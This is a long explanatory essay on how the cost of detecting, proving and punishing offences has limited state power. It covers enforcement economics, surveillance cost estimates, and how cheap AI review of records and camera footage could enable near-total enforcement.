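# The Cost of Enforcing Laws as a Safeguard for Liberty, and What Cheap AI Changes

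## What it costs to enforce a law

Enforcement friction is the money, time, staff and cooperation that a government needs to detect, prove and punish breaches of a rule. No government has had enough of these to punish every breach of every law, so most laws have worked as threats that officials carry out now and then. Some legal scholars think the expense of enforcement has protected ordinary people from the state, and that artificial intelligence (AI) may remove that protection by making enforcement cheap.

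A speed limit shows how much the cost of enforcement matters. Hacker News commenter jerf compares three ways the government could run a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour. It could post the sign and do nothing more, post the sign and send out a patrol when officers are available, or post the sign and have a robot enforce the limit to the exact mile. The text of the law is the same in each case, but drivers face three different policies. Jerf adds that legislators wrote centuries of laws half-aware that enforcement would be difficult and expensive, and that nobody votes on the change when a robot replaces the patrols.

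Drivers already know that the posted speed limit differs from the one police enforce. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren describes Interstate 270 in suburban Maryland, where the posted limit is 55 mph and anyone who drives at 55 risks a rear-end collision. He calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", in which the activists who wanted the rule get it on paper.

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) describes the team's earlier experiment, which found that an automated system could issue a typical driver more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip, on a commuting route where police stationed two cars at most and often none. That is about one ticket every seven seconds, which is possible only if the program counts one stretch of speeding many times. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how badly people drive, but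 it shows what odd results a rule produces when it was written with a roadside officer in mind and a machine applies it to a continuous stream of readings.

### Watching, analysis, action

Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into three stages: surveillance, analysis and action. Surveillance includes anything that brings a possible offence to official notice, such as a victim's report, an officer's observation, a radar gun or a camera. Analysis starts once there is reason to think that someone has broken the law. It covers identifying the suspect, weighing the evidence, deciding whether to go to trial and holding the trial, and it ends with a verdict and a sentence. Action means carrying out the sentence, whether that is a ticket in the post, probation or prison.

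Human surveillance mostly covers one target at a time. In *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about police who tracked a suspect's car by GPS, the justices who wrote separately estimated that following the car for four weeks by traditional means would have taken a large team of agents. Justice Samuel Alito wrote, in a passage quoted by the privacy blog TeachPrivacy, that people had expected that the police "simply could not" secretly log every movement of a car for so long. Police also rely on victims and witnesses, since an offence that no officer sees and no one reports stays unknown.

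Analyzing a possible violation takes detectives to interview witnesses, prosecutors to read files, and judges and juries to hear cases. In the early United States, much of this burden fell on victims, who generally decided whether and how to seek redress in the criminal courts. Public prosecutors took over those decisions during the nineteenth century, according to *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025), a law review article. Acting on the result also takes staff, from the officers who hand out tickets to those who supervise probationers and guard prisoners.

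A red-light camera system can complete all three stages with hardly anyone involved. In the system that Hartzog and colleagues describe, a sensor triggers the camera when a car crosses into the junction on red, and the pictures record the date, the time and the car's speed. Many cameras allow a grace period of a tenth to a fifth of a second. A computer uses the number plate to find the registered owner's address, a printer produces the ticket, and the post delivers it.

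Some cities have a person review camera tickets before mailing them. In Modesto, California, a police officer named Steve Silva reviewed every camera ticket. He had about 40 cases each morning and spent a few hours on them, or several minutes per case. He rejected about 20 percent because the photograph was poor, a large vehicle hid the line, or he could not identify the driver. Without his review, the city would have mailed about eight more tickets a day that an experienced officer thought unsound.

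Silva's desk also shows why a saving at one stage may not make the whole process cheap. Cameras that run continuously produce more cases to review, so the city must hire more reviewers, ignore some cases, or automate the review too. Hartzog and colleagues expect pressure to automate the remaining stages, and propose that governments deliberately preserve some inefficiency.

### Total and selective enforcement

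The detection rate is the share of breaches of a rule that the authorities find out about. It limits how much a rule can be enforced, and enforcement usually falls well below that limit because officials have discretion, the lawful freedom to give a warning, ignore a breach, bring a charge or drop a case. Joseph Goldstein (1998), in *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process*, observes that legislatures write criminal laws as if they were commands to the police, while police decisions not to act largely set the outer limit of law enforcement.

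Some laws leave far more to officials than others. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) collected the ordinances of American cities and counties and scored them for enforcement discretion, meaning how far a citizen's exposure to enforcement depends on official choice instead of the citizen's own conduct. A law scores high when both its conditions are so vague or so common that a great many people meet them and its wording lets officials decide whether, when and against whom to act. A law that exposes everyone but demands uniform enforcement leaves officials little choice. When only a few patrols enforce a speed limit, nearly every driver qualifies for a ticket and officers pick who gets one, even though the law may appear on paper to demand uniform enforcement.

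Total enforcement means pursuing every breach of a rule, or nearly every one. In *Police Discretion* (1963), Herman Goldstein called this "full enforcement", meaning that police would enforce all criminal statutes and city ordinances, at all times, against all offenders. Legal scholars now more often write of "perfect enforcement". In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) uses the phrase for a regime in which officials or machines discover and penalise even the most minor infractions. He says enforcement has been partial until now because people and their organisations have limited capacity.

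Even a machine that catches every violation enforces only the version of the rule that somebody programmed. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system that rules on balls and strikes, describes a deliberate gap between a clear rule and its technological enforcement. Earlier writing on perfect enforcement had assumed that machines would apply rules to the letter. The grace period on a red-light camera is a similar, small gap. Whoever sets it at 0.2 seconds is making a decision that the officer at the junction used to make.

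Selective enforcement means pursuing some people who break a rule and not others who break it in the same way. Any shortage of staff produces some of it. Who gets pursued may depend on chance, as when a patrol stops whichever speeding car it happens to meet, or on prejudice or a grudge. The first person to reply to jerf on the forum welcomed more precise enforcement, arguing that officers who choose whom to go after gain an unearned power to change the law. That person conceded that rules and penalties would have to change once enforcement became accurate, and that legal systems are slow to change them.

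### The claim and the reply

The claim being tested is that high costs kept governments from enforcing every law and from searching everyone's life for something to punish.

In April 1940, Robert Jackson, then Attorney General of the United States, told the country's chief federal prosecutors that if the Justice Department made even a pretence of reaching every probable violation of federal law, ten times its staff would be inadequate. He said that a local police force that strictly enforced the traffic laws would arrest half the drivers on any given morning. He also said that the statute books hold so many offences that a prosecutor who starts from a person instead of a crime has a fair chance of finding a technical violation by almost anyone. He described this method as "picking the man and then searching the law books". The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even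 Today* (2026) reproduces the speech in full.

Jackson's speech is good evidence that high cost prevented total enforcement, but mixed evidence that it protected liberty. A shortage of staff forces a prosecutor to choose cases, and Jackson feared that a prosecutor who can choose cases can choose defendants. High cost limited how many people a government could treat this way, since somebody had to search the law books and put investigators to work on each of them, but it did not protect a person the prosecutor had already picked.

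Officials also leave many laws unenforced for reasons other than cost. In 1930 the political scientist Schuyler Wallace published a survey of district attorneys, the local prosecutors of the United States. Almost all of the roughly 300 who replied admitted that they never enforced many of the laws on the books, including Sunday closing laws, bans on adultery and parts of the traffic code. Wallace had asked about "archaic or unpopular laws", so public opinion must account for much of what he found. Free detection alone would not have led a prosecutor to enforce an adultery law he thought absurd. Any test of the claim that the cost of enforcement protects liberty has to separate the laws that officials could not afford to enforce from those they did not want to enforce.

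The main reply is that high enforcement costs mostly protected the wealthy, the well-connected and the reputable, because officials who could not pursue everyone tended to overlook them. High costs also left victims without help. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* lists lynching, rape, domestic violence and crimes by the police among the offences that went unpunished in many times and places.

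### Why enforcement is getting cheaper

Costs have fallen for three separate reasons, and AI in the current sense is only the most recent.

Sensors now do much of the surveillance that officers once did. The GPS tracker in *Jones* did the work of a team of agents, and a red-light camera does the work of an officer posted at the junction. Hartzog and colleagues describe the K5, a 300-pound security robot that could scan 1,500 number plates a minute at an estimated $6.25 an hour, a dollar below the federal minimum wage. Reading plates requires only a narrow kind of image recognition, which was on sale well before today's general-purpose models.

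Linked databases have taken over much of the work of identifying people, as the facts of *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) show. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a phone, but the investigation then stalled. In June the police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service had been storing each user's position about every two minutes. Over three rounds of narrowing, Google identified three users, including Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury later charged. The process did not depend on AI. Google had already gathered the data, so the police only had to write an application. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that acquiring such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable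 searches.

Even with sensors and databases, staff such as Silva and prosecutors still did most of the reading. AI reduces the cost of that work. For the ordinance collection, Peskoff and colleagues ran about seven million pages of local law, from 9,239 cities and counties, through a model that turns page images into text. The processing cost roughly $0.30 per 1,000 pages, or about $2,100 in total. A clerk who read a page a minute would need some 58 working years. Other models then sorted the passages, separating rules and penalties from tables of contents and procedure. When a stronger model rechecked the hardest 5.5 percent of the labels, it agreed with only about 60 percent of them.

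Kolt expects AI agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, to go much further. They could look for tax evasion and fraud in government payments, and they could monitor street cameras and issue citations for traffic violations. He thinks they may eventually decide which laws to enforce and against whom, which would give them the discretion that Jackson worried about in human prosecutors.

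In Jackson's speech, the prosecutor who had picked his man still had to find an offence. A first search for one through nearly all the published local law in the United States now takes only computing time. Peskoff and colleagues built their collection of these laws for research, and they warn that it cannot settle which rule governs a particular person or piece of land. A government also still needs facts about the person, which it must get from its sensors, its databases and people willing to talk.

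## How limited budgets shape who is pursued

An agency can pursue only as many offenders as its budget will pay for. Suppose N people break a rule in a year, pursuing each one costs c, and the agency has B to spend. The share it can pursue is B ÷ (c × N), up to a maximum of 1.

The share of offenders an agency can pursue depends heavily on c, the cost of a case from detection to penalty. In a hypothetical example, a million people break a rule and the agency has $5 million. If a case costs $500, the agency can afford 10,000 cases, enough to pursue 1 percent of offenders. At $50 a case it can pursue 10 percent, and at $5 it can pursue everyone.

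The $500 is within the range of real cases. The economist Gary Becker cites official estimates that American police and courts spent about $500 on each major felony reported in 1965, and about $2,000 on each arrest (Becker (1974), first published in 1968 and reprinted in *Crime and Punishment*).

The cost of a case covers watching, analysis and action, and making only one of them cheaper achieves little. Say the $500 splits into $200 for watching, $250 for analysis and $50 for action. If sensors and databases made watching free, the cost would fall to $300 and the share would rise from 1 percent to 1.7 percent. If AI made analysis free while officers still did the watching, the share would rise to 2 percent. Both together would cut the cost to $50 and raise the share to 10 percent, where it would stay until action became cheaper too. In this example, most of AI's effect depends on sensors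 and databases already being in place.

Costs also differ between offences, which affects who gets pursued. A burglary case may need witnesses who are afraid to testify, while a drug possession charge needs only the drugs. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (Bambauer, 2024) describes the criminal-law scholar William Stuntz's hypothesis that police turned towards drug and gun possession because finding the contraband is enough to prove the charge. If Stuntz was right, tight budgets pushed police towards the people who were cheapest to convict, rather than just reducing enforcement evenly. The same pressure also shapes tax audits, with racial consequences.

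### Chance times size

Becker assumes that a would-be offender weighs both the chance of punishment and its size. The expected penalty is the two multiplied together, so a $200 fine with a 1 percent chance of detection has an expected cost of $2 per offence. If the authorities catch every offence, the expected cost is $200. Someone who breaks the rule 300 times a year would pay about three fines, or $600, at the 1 percent rate and $60,000 with full detection.

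| Cost per case | Offenders pursued | Share pursued | Expected cost of a $200 fine | Budget that would hold the share at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10,000 | 1% | $2 | $5,000,000 |
| $50 | 100,000 | 10% | $20 | $500,000 |
| $5 | 1,000,000 | 100% | $200 | $50,000 |

*Illustrative figures: one million offenders and a budget of $5 million.*

Becker's full model allows for attitudes to risk. If Y is the gain from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the chance of conviction and U is the value a person places on an amount of money, the offender's expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). For a person who neither likes nor dislikes risk, only the product of p and f matters. A government can then save money by catching fewer people and punishing them more severely, and at the extreme it would catch almost nobody and ruin those it caught. Becker thought this helped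 to explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture, since more police obviously cost money and longer sentences seemed not to.

Becker also discusses the limits of this trade. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very harsh. Offenders also seem to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in the model means that they like risk. Bambauer similarly reads the later research as showing that better detection reliably reduces crime, while longer sentences do little or may even increase it. So a certain $200 fine would probably change behaviour more than a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $20,000 fine, although the expected penalty is the same.

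In the same model, the best punishment becomes milder as catching people gets cheaper. If every penalty were a fine, Becker's best fine would equal the harm that one more offence does to other people, plus any cost of detection. The economist George Stigler made the adjustment for risk explicit by dividing the sum of the harm and the costs by the probability of detection. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) works this through for mislabelled textiles. By that rule, a $200 fine with a 1 percent chance of detection corresponds to about $2 of harm and cost, so at full detection the fine should drop to about $2.

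Becker suggested that something like this had already happened, since punishments became milder over the long run as policing improved. But that correlation spans many decades, so it doesn't show that a legislature would change the fines quickly enough to help someone who gets a $200 ticket every morning.

### Budgets as a way of softening laws

Stigler argues that societies don't enforce their laws completely mainly because of the cost, and he asks how much enforcement they should buy. In his view, an agency should stop spending when another dollar of enforcement would prevent only a dollar of harm. He wanted the Secret Service to apply this test to counterfeiting, which it reported had cost the public $1,658,100.75 in fiscal 1967. The agency spent perhaps half of its $17 million budget on suppressing counterfeiting that year.

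On this reasoning, a government should buy more enforcement as it gets cheaper, provided the rule is worth enforcing. In his conclusion, Stigler suggests a second reason agencies are underfunded, which is that voters may not want the law enforced. If they come to see ordinary speeding as a minor offence, their representatives can cut the enforcement budget so that the agency deals only with extreme cases. Changing the budget each year is much easier than changing the statute, and Stigler thought this flexibility desirable.

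Budget cuts lose most of their effect when enforcement is cheap. When a case costs $500, cutting a $5 million budget by a fifth means that 2,000 fewer people get a penalty, and 99.2 percent of offenders escape. When a case costs $5, the agency can still pursue 80 percent of offenders after the same cut. Legislators who wanted to return to 1 percent would have to cut the budget from $5 million to $50,000, which would look like abolishing the agency. They would probably have to amend the law instead, and the difficulty of doing that is why legislators used the budget route Stigler described.

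The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that cost explains lax enforcement. In a 2021 post on Econlib, he points out that by Becker's logic, a government can make up for rare detection with enormous fines, which raise revenue. Yet the penalties for most regulatory offences stay mild. Caplan argues that this is because voters like strict laws but hate seeing them strictly enforced. A government that seized an old woman's house over a building regulation would look monstrous even if the regulation saved lives, so a homeowner who adds a bathroom without a permit has little to fear.

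This explains mild penalties well, and it fits the adultery and Sunday closing laws that prosecutors in 1930 admitted to ignoring. It gives people less reason to feel safe from automated enforcement. The harsh measures Caplan lists, such as surprise inspections and confiscated homes, are what a government needs when it can catch very few people. A government that catches everyone can get obedience with small fines, which don't attract news coverage.

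Stigler also complains that an enforcement agency does not fully count the costs it imposes on the people it deals with, and he wanted its budget to include the defence costs of those who turn out to be innocent. The omission matters more as cases get cheaper. If answering an accusation takes a morning worth $100 to the recipient, an agency that sends a million notices at $5 each spends $5 million and uses up $100 million of the recipients' time. When a case cost the agency $500, it had a financial reason to check before accusing anyone.

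### When punishment pays

Economists often compare punishments by the total cost, including the offender's losses, of producing a given amount of deterrence. Friedman explains the usual ranking in *The Case Against Efficient Punishment*. A prisoner loses years of freedom and the public pays for the prison, so the total cost is well above the offender's loss. The total cost of an execution is roughly the offender's life, with little added. A fine has no net cost, because the state gains what the offender pays. On that measure, a government should use fines wherever people can pay them, and prison last.

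David Friedman thinks the ranking leaves out the incentives of the people who do the punishing. He takes the point from Larry Niven's story "The Jigsaw Man", in which the state harvests the organs of executed criminals. Anyone who might need a transplant gains from having more capital crimes, and by the end of the story these include dangerous driving. Friedman once proposed in an online argument that convicts who could not pay their fines should work them off. His opponent replied that colonial governments in Africa had done something similar, finding excuses to convict local people whenever they wanted a road built. Friedman gives no source for this colonial example. His modern example, civil forfeiture, is better known. American police can seize cash that they link to a crime even if the owner is never convicted. The owner then has to go to court to recover it, and the police department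 may keep whatever the owner does not win back.

An expensive punishment removes that temptation. Friedman argues in *Different Arguments* that people generally decide badly when someone else bears most of the cost. A government that imprisons people at least pays part of the cost itself.

The argument concerns the cost of action, and AI mostly lowers the cost of the two stages before it, but the stages interact. If an agency keeps its fines, a $200 fine loses it $300 when the case costs $500 and earns it $195 when the case costs $5. At the lower cost, the agency no longer depends on its budget. Prison is different, because software that finds more offenders does not make cells cheaper. Even in 1965, by Becker's figures, a day of punishment cost anything from 38 cents for an adult on probation to $11 for a young person in detention. Officials who detected a hundred times as many offences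 could not jail all the offenders, and would rely on fines, probation and suspended licences. The restraint Friedman describes would therefore survive best where the punishment is most severe.

### Picking the person first

High cost did not protect a person whom an official had already picked. If a thorough investigation of one person costs $100,000, the agency with $5 million can afford 50 investigations, enough to cover every enemy of a government that has 50. The 1 percent chance in the table assumes that the agency picks people at random, so it does not apply to somebody the agency has already chosen.

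In *The Federal Prosecutor*, Jackson (1940) told an audience of prosecutors how easily they could hurt someone. They could have a citizen's friends interviewed. They could also present one side of a case to a grand jury in secret, obtain an indictment, and dismiss the case before trial, so that the defence never had a hearing. None of this requires a conviction, so it can cost far less per target than a full prosecution.

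Jackson said prosecutors should choose the cases where the offence is most flagrant, the public harm greatest and the proof most certain. He warned that those who ignored these grounds were likely to pursue people with the "wrong political views", among others. He singled out cases about "subversive activities" because the term, unlike murder or larceny, had no clear legal definition. He relied on the prosecutor's character for protection and did not suggest that a shortage of staff would protect anyone.

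Even without AI, electronic records make it easier to choose a person first and then look for something to use against them. Bambauer mentions the National Security Agency's strategy of using the pornography habits of religious radicals to discredit them. The agency started with the people, and the habits it found were legal.

Cheap analysis lets a fixed budget cover more people. Databases now hold many of the facts about a target, and language models can check them against the statutes. If that cut the cost of a first search from $100,000 to $100, the same $5 million would cover 50,000 people instead of 50, enough to investigate a movement's members as well as its leaders. A person would still have to check what the model found and take the case to court, so 50,000 searches would not lead to 50,000 convictions. They could still produce 50,000 files, and an official can use a file to threaten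 someone without going to court.

Cheap enforcement also makes a threat against everyone believable. The agency in the earlier example can afford 10,000 cases at $500 each. If a million people break the rule, each faces a 1 percent risk of being pursued. If 990,000 of them back down, the agency can pursue all of the remaining 10,000. Mass disobedience is therefore safe only while enough people take part, and the government's threat works only if people expect each other to give in. At $5 a case, the agency can punish all million, so joining a crowd no longer protects anyone. Everybody knows this, and most will obey.

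When the threat of punishment becomes far more effective, the agency may punish hardly anyone. A count of fines or arrests would then make the government look lenient.

### What low detection made tolerable

Bambauer describes American criminal justice as an unspoken compromise. The state has criminal laws that cover a vast range of conduct, harsh sentences, and police and prosecutors who can choose freely whom to pursue. In return, the public has privacy rights that nearly guarantee a low rate of detection. Broad laws, harsh sentences, and free choice of targets would each be frightening if the authorities knew about every offence, and people put up with them because the authorities do not.

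Her detection figures are low even for serious crime. Victims report only about half of violent crimes and a third of property crimes. Police clear about 42 percent of the reported violent crimes and under 15 percent of the reported property crimes. She puts the chance of prosecution at probably under 20 percent for any one violent crime and at 7 percent for a property crime.

The Supreme Court has done little to limit police discretion over whom to stop or arrest for minor offences. In *Atwater v. City of Lago Vista* (2001) it upheld the arrest of a woman for a seatbelt offence while she was driving with two small children. In *Whren v. United States* (1996) it refused to consider whether police had used a minor traffic offence as a pretext for stopping a driver.

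Bambauer worries about what she calls a filtered dragnet. This is a search through many people's data that starts from the details of a crime, alerts the police only when someone very probably committed it, and hides everything irrelevant. DNA matching and searches for phones near a crime scene are close to this. Most of her examples rely on large databases and ordinary matching, though a few, such as facial recognition, need machine learning. They would have arrived without the recent advances in AI.

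A search of this kind is the reverse of the method Jackson feared, since the police do not know whose name will come out. If the name belongs to a friend of the mayor, they will find it awkward to ignore. Bambauer therefore considers these tools a real improvement on police hunches. After the Virginia robbery that led to *Chatrie*, investigators first pursued two innocent people, a tipster's ex-boyfriend and someone who owned the same kind of car as the getaway vehicle.

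Officials still have discretion at other points. Police decide which crimes to run through the system, in which neighbourhoods and against which database, and prosecutors can drop whatever it turns up. If nearly everyone has committed some offence and the state knows about all of them, officials no longer need to search for an offence by someone they dislike. They can prosecute that person and overlook other people's offences. Bambauer calls this a risk of tyranny and proposes that courts limit crimes and sentences in exchange for better detection.

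Whether nearly everyone breaks the law depends on the offence. Bambauer cites Tom Tyler's survey of Chicago residents, in which people admitted to occasional traffic and neighbourhood violations, but more than 90 percent said they had never stolen anything. A government that detected every theft would therefore charge only a minority, while one that detected every traffic offence would have evidence against most adults. Under *Atwater*, the police can arrest people for even the most minor traffic offences.

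Bambauer argues that low detection rates led to harsh laws as well as making them bearable. Frightened communities that could not get burglars caught demanded longer sentences, and Becker's idea of making punishment more severe rather than more certain appealed to politicians because it was cheap. Legislatures also created lesser crimes, such as drug offences, partly so that police could arrest people who could not be convicted of worse ones. If she is right, the cost of enforcement helped create the harsh laws that it protected people from.

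The evidence for this is suggestive. Bambauer notes that punching someone in the nose would bring under six months in jail in Britain or France and about three years in the United States. But her American figure comes from federal sentencing statistics, and federal courts hear few ordinary assault cases. Low detection cannot explain the whole difference, because British police also leave most thefts unsolved, so politics must account for much of it.

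### Who went without protection

Low detection has always been harder on some people than others. Bambauer, citing Natapoff's *Underenforcement* (2006), accepts that crime the state fails to deter is also oppressive and unequal. She says that police solve even fewer crimes in black neighbourhoods than elsewhere, and quotes Stuntz's view that poor black neighbourhoods get too little of the policing that does good and too much of the kind that does harm. Both can happen at once because a possession charge costs little to bring, while a murder inquiry is expensive. Capers notes in *The Under-Policed* that about a third of the 2.2 million people behind bars in the United States were in jails rather than prisons, which suggests that many were there for minor offences.

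Cheaper detection would reduce some of this neglect. A study that Bambauer cites compared emergency calls in Washington, D.C., with data from microphones that detect gunfire, and found that residents reported only 12 percent of the incidents the microphones picked up. Under-reporting was worst in poor and minority neighbourhoods. Microphones can mistake other noises for shots, so the true share reported may be higher. Even so, a police force that waits for calls will underestimate the shooting in places where people have least reason to call. Using sensors to detect gunfire more cheaply would help the people whom limited budgets had served worst.

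Other neglect has little to do with money. Tuerkheimer (2016), in *Underenforcement as Unequal Protection*, finds that pervasive bias affects police decisions not to investigate rapes, and criticizes critics of the police for looking only at excessive enforcement. Cheaper detection does not help a victim who has already reported the crime to an officer who does not believe her. Dana and Tuerkheimer (2017), in *After Flint*, extend the argument from crime to environmental regulation, treating the poisoned water supply of Flint, Michigan, as a typical case of the same failure.

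In housing law, shortages of public and private money combine to limit enforcement. *(Under)Enforcement of Poor Tenants' Rights* (Sabbeth, 2019) describes millions of American tenants who live with toxic mould, or without heat, running water or electricity, in clear violation of the law. Both the government and the tenants can take landlords to court, but Sabbeth argues that enforcement is rare because the tenants are poor.

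Stigler wrote that the state leaves people to detect minor offences against themselves and to carry much of the burden of prosecution, but he did not dwell on who loses by this. A shop or a bank can pay for that work, but a tenant without heat usually cannot. She can tell for herself that the radiator is cold, and an AI program might write her complaint for almost nothing, but she would still need an inspector or a judge willing to act on it.

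## The falling cost of surveillance

Tracking one person became cheap well before AI could help. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated the cost of each method American agents have used to track someone's location. Soltani recalls in *The Cost of Surveillance* that the idea came from a hearing where a congressman asked how tracking someone by GPS differs from following them down the street.

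### What it costs to follow someone

Bankston and Soltani based their cost estimates on the facts of *Jones*, in which federal agents secretly tracked a car around the clock through a city and its suburbs. An FBI agent of average experience cost about $131,000 a year in salary, benefits and extra pay for long hours. Agents worked about 2,600 hours a year, so an hour of an agent's time cost about $50.

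A single agent on foot will eventually lose the target or attract notice. To stay hidden, agents use a "surveillance box", in which five of them surround the target so that one can follow whichever way the target turns. This costs $250 an hour. Following a car in the same way takes five cars with an agent in each, and costs $275 an hour, including about $5 an hour to run each car.

A beeper is a radio transmitter that agents hide in the car. It cuts the team to two people in one vehicle, because they can pick up its signal from two to four miles away, but both have to stay on duty the whole time. A GPS tracker works without anyone on duty. Two agents spend an hour fitting the device and another hour removing it, which costs $200 in labor, and the tracking company charges about $40 a month. Tracking therefore costs about $240 whether it lasts one day or 28.

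A phone company already knows where its customers' phones are, so agents only have to ask and pay a fee. In 2009 the fees ranged from Sprint's $30 a month to T-Mobile's $100 a day.

| Method | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $1,200 | $8,400 | $33,600 | $50 |
| Covert team of five on foot | $6,000 | $42,000 | $168,000 | $250 |
| One car, two agents | $2,520 | $17,640 | $70,560 | $105 |
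| Covert team in five cars | $6,600 | $46,200 | $184,800 | $275 |
| Beeper, one car, two agents | $2,720 | $17,840 | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $240 | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone, T-Mobile | $100 | $700 | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| Phone, AT&T | $125 | $275 | $800 | $1.19 |
| Phone, Sprint | $30 | $30 | $30 | $0.04 |

*Estimates by Bankston and Soltani.*

Tracking someone for 28 days with the five cars cost 770 times as much as with the GPS tracker. The cost fell because of satellites, phone networks and the companies' own records, not AI.

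The change in scale matters as much as the change in price. After the decision in *Jones*, the FBI said it had to switch off 3,000 GPS trackers or get warrants for them. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following 3,000 people with teams of five would take 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the Bureau had. That estimate is too low, because keeping five agents on duty around the clock takes 840 hours of work a week. Each agent works about 50 hours a week, so one target would need nearly 17 agents and 3,000 targets would need about 50,000.

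### The tenfold rule

Bankston and Soltani used these prices to propose a rule for judges. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the old one cost, they argue, using it is a search under the Fourth Amendment, and the police should normally need a warrant.

The rule fits two earlier Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983) the Court let police follow a beeper along public roads without a warrant, and a beeper tail costs about two-fifths as much as a tail with five cars. In *Jones* five justices objected to four weeks of GPS tracking, which costs about a three-hundredth as much as a beeper tail. But Bankston and Soltani knew these cases when they chose the rule, so the match is a weak test of it, and they concede that the threshold of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

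Bankston and Soltani's rule gives strange results for short periods, even with their own prices. A GPS tracker costs $240 however briefly agents use it, while a beeper tail costs $200 to set up and $105 an hour after that. The beeper tail costs ten times as much as the GPS tracker only after about 21 hours, so under the rule an afternoon of GPS tracking would not be a search. Two hours of covert pursuit in five cars costs $550. If the carriers charge for at least a full day, two hours of phone tracking costs $30 from Sprint and $125 from AT&T, so agents would need a warrant to track a Sprint customer but not an AT&T customer. Bankston and Soltani say that the rule covers phone tracking of any length, but they compare hourly rates over a day or more.

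The rule does not restrict the Stingray, a device that imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones reveal their location. Using one takes two agents in a car, so it costs the same $105 an hour as an ordinary tail, even though it also picks up the phones of people who are not suspected of anything.

### The cost of looking at the results

Bankston and Soltani count only the cost of acquiring the location. They leave out the equipment and, more importantly, the work of reviewing what it records. An agent who tails a car sees what happens along the way, but somebody has to read the coordinates a tracker produces.

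For one car, the cost of reviewing the data hardly changes the comparison. If an agent spends an hour a day on the GPS data, 28 days of review add $1,400. The total of $1,640 is still about a fortieth of the cost of a beeper tail.

One camera records 8,760 hours of video a year, and paying somebody $50 an hour to watch it all would cost $438,000. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* argues that this kind of expense limited the police. After a murder in Los Angeles, they could not go through the phone records of everyone in the area, because nearly all of those people had nothing to do with the case and the public was paying for the officers' time. Shopkeepers' cameras had already made it cheap to record a street corner, and the essay argues that language models now make it cheap to review the records.

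Governments also hold a great deal of text that nobody reads. Banks and other firms send FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, about four million reports of suspicious activity a year. FinCEN reads almost none of them, according to Patrick McKenzie in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, although immigration agents search the database about a million times a year. Cost is only part of the explanation. Spending ten minutes on each report would take about 670,000 hours and cost $33 million at the FBI rate, which the federal government could afford. Following up on the reports would cost much more. Cheap reading by AI would not remove the cost of follow-up, but it would let the government pick out the few thousand reports that deserved it.

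### Pricing every camera in America

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, priced the review of every surveillance camera in the United States in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026). The episode came out in March, during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or image, and Patel's estimate works like this:

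1. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so a model that looks at one frame every 10 seconds sees 3,153,600 frames from each camera.
2. At 1,000 tokens a frame, that makes about 3.15 billion tokens.
3. Patel says that fairly good open-source models cost 10 cents per million tokens, so each camera costs about $315 a year, or 86 cents a day.
4. He puts the number of cameras at 100 million, which brings the total to $31.5 billion. He rounds it to $30 billion.

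This work would take about 337 million people, roughly the population of the country, if each watched one screen for 2,600 hours a year.

Patel adds that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year. At that rate, the bill would be $3 billion in 2027, $300 million in 2028 and about $3 million in 2030. He remarks that by 2030 it will cost less than remodelling the White House. The bill would be about $5.6 billion in December 2026, nine months after the episode.

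Other prices give different totals. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, cites a December 2024 calculation by the technologist Simon Willison that a Google model could analyze 68,000 personal photographs for $1.68. Stanley also estimates that analyzing streamed video costs roughly 10 cents an hour. The number of cameras is uncertain too. *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes a court brief by employees of OpenAI and Google that gives a figure of about 70 million cameras in the United States in 2018.

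| Change to Patel's assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras | $22 billion |
| One frame every second | $315 billion |
| A motion sensor discards nine frames in ten | $3.2 billion |
| Willison's price per photograph | $7.8 billion |
| Stanley's price per hour of video | $88 billion |

Willison's price per image, from fifteen months earlier, was a quarter of Patel's, so Patel did not start from the cheapest option. The comparison also shows that the price of analyzing an image need not fall tenfold every year. Patel's rate of decline applies to a fixed level of ability, and a government that wanted better analysis might spend its savings on better models.

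A frame every 10 seconds would show who was standing on a corner, but it could miss one man handing another a bag. Patel also leaves out the cost of storing the video, transmitting it, and generating the model's written output, but those costs would change the total less than the choice of frame rate does.

#### False alarms

Checking the results may cost more than producing them. At Patel's rate the cameras would supply 864 billion frames a day. If the model wrongly raised an alarm on one frame in a million, which would be very good, there would be 864,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 10,000 full-time staff and cost $1.3 billion a year. With one false alarm in 100,000 frames, it would take 100,000 staff and $13 billion. Software could group some of these alarms, since a single mistake often repeats over many frames. But staff costs do not fall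 tenfold every year. By 2030, on Patel's assumptions, the machines would cost $3 million and the people checking their alarms would still cost at least $1 billion.

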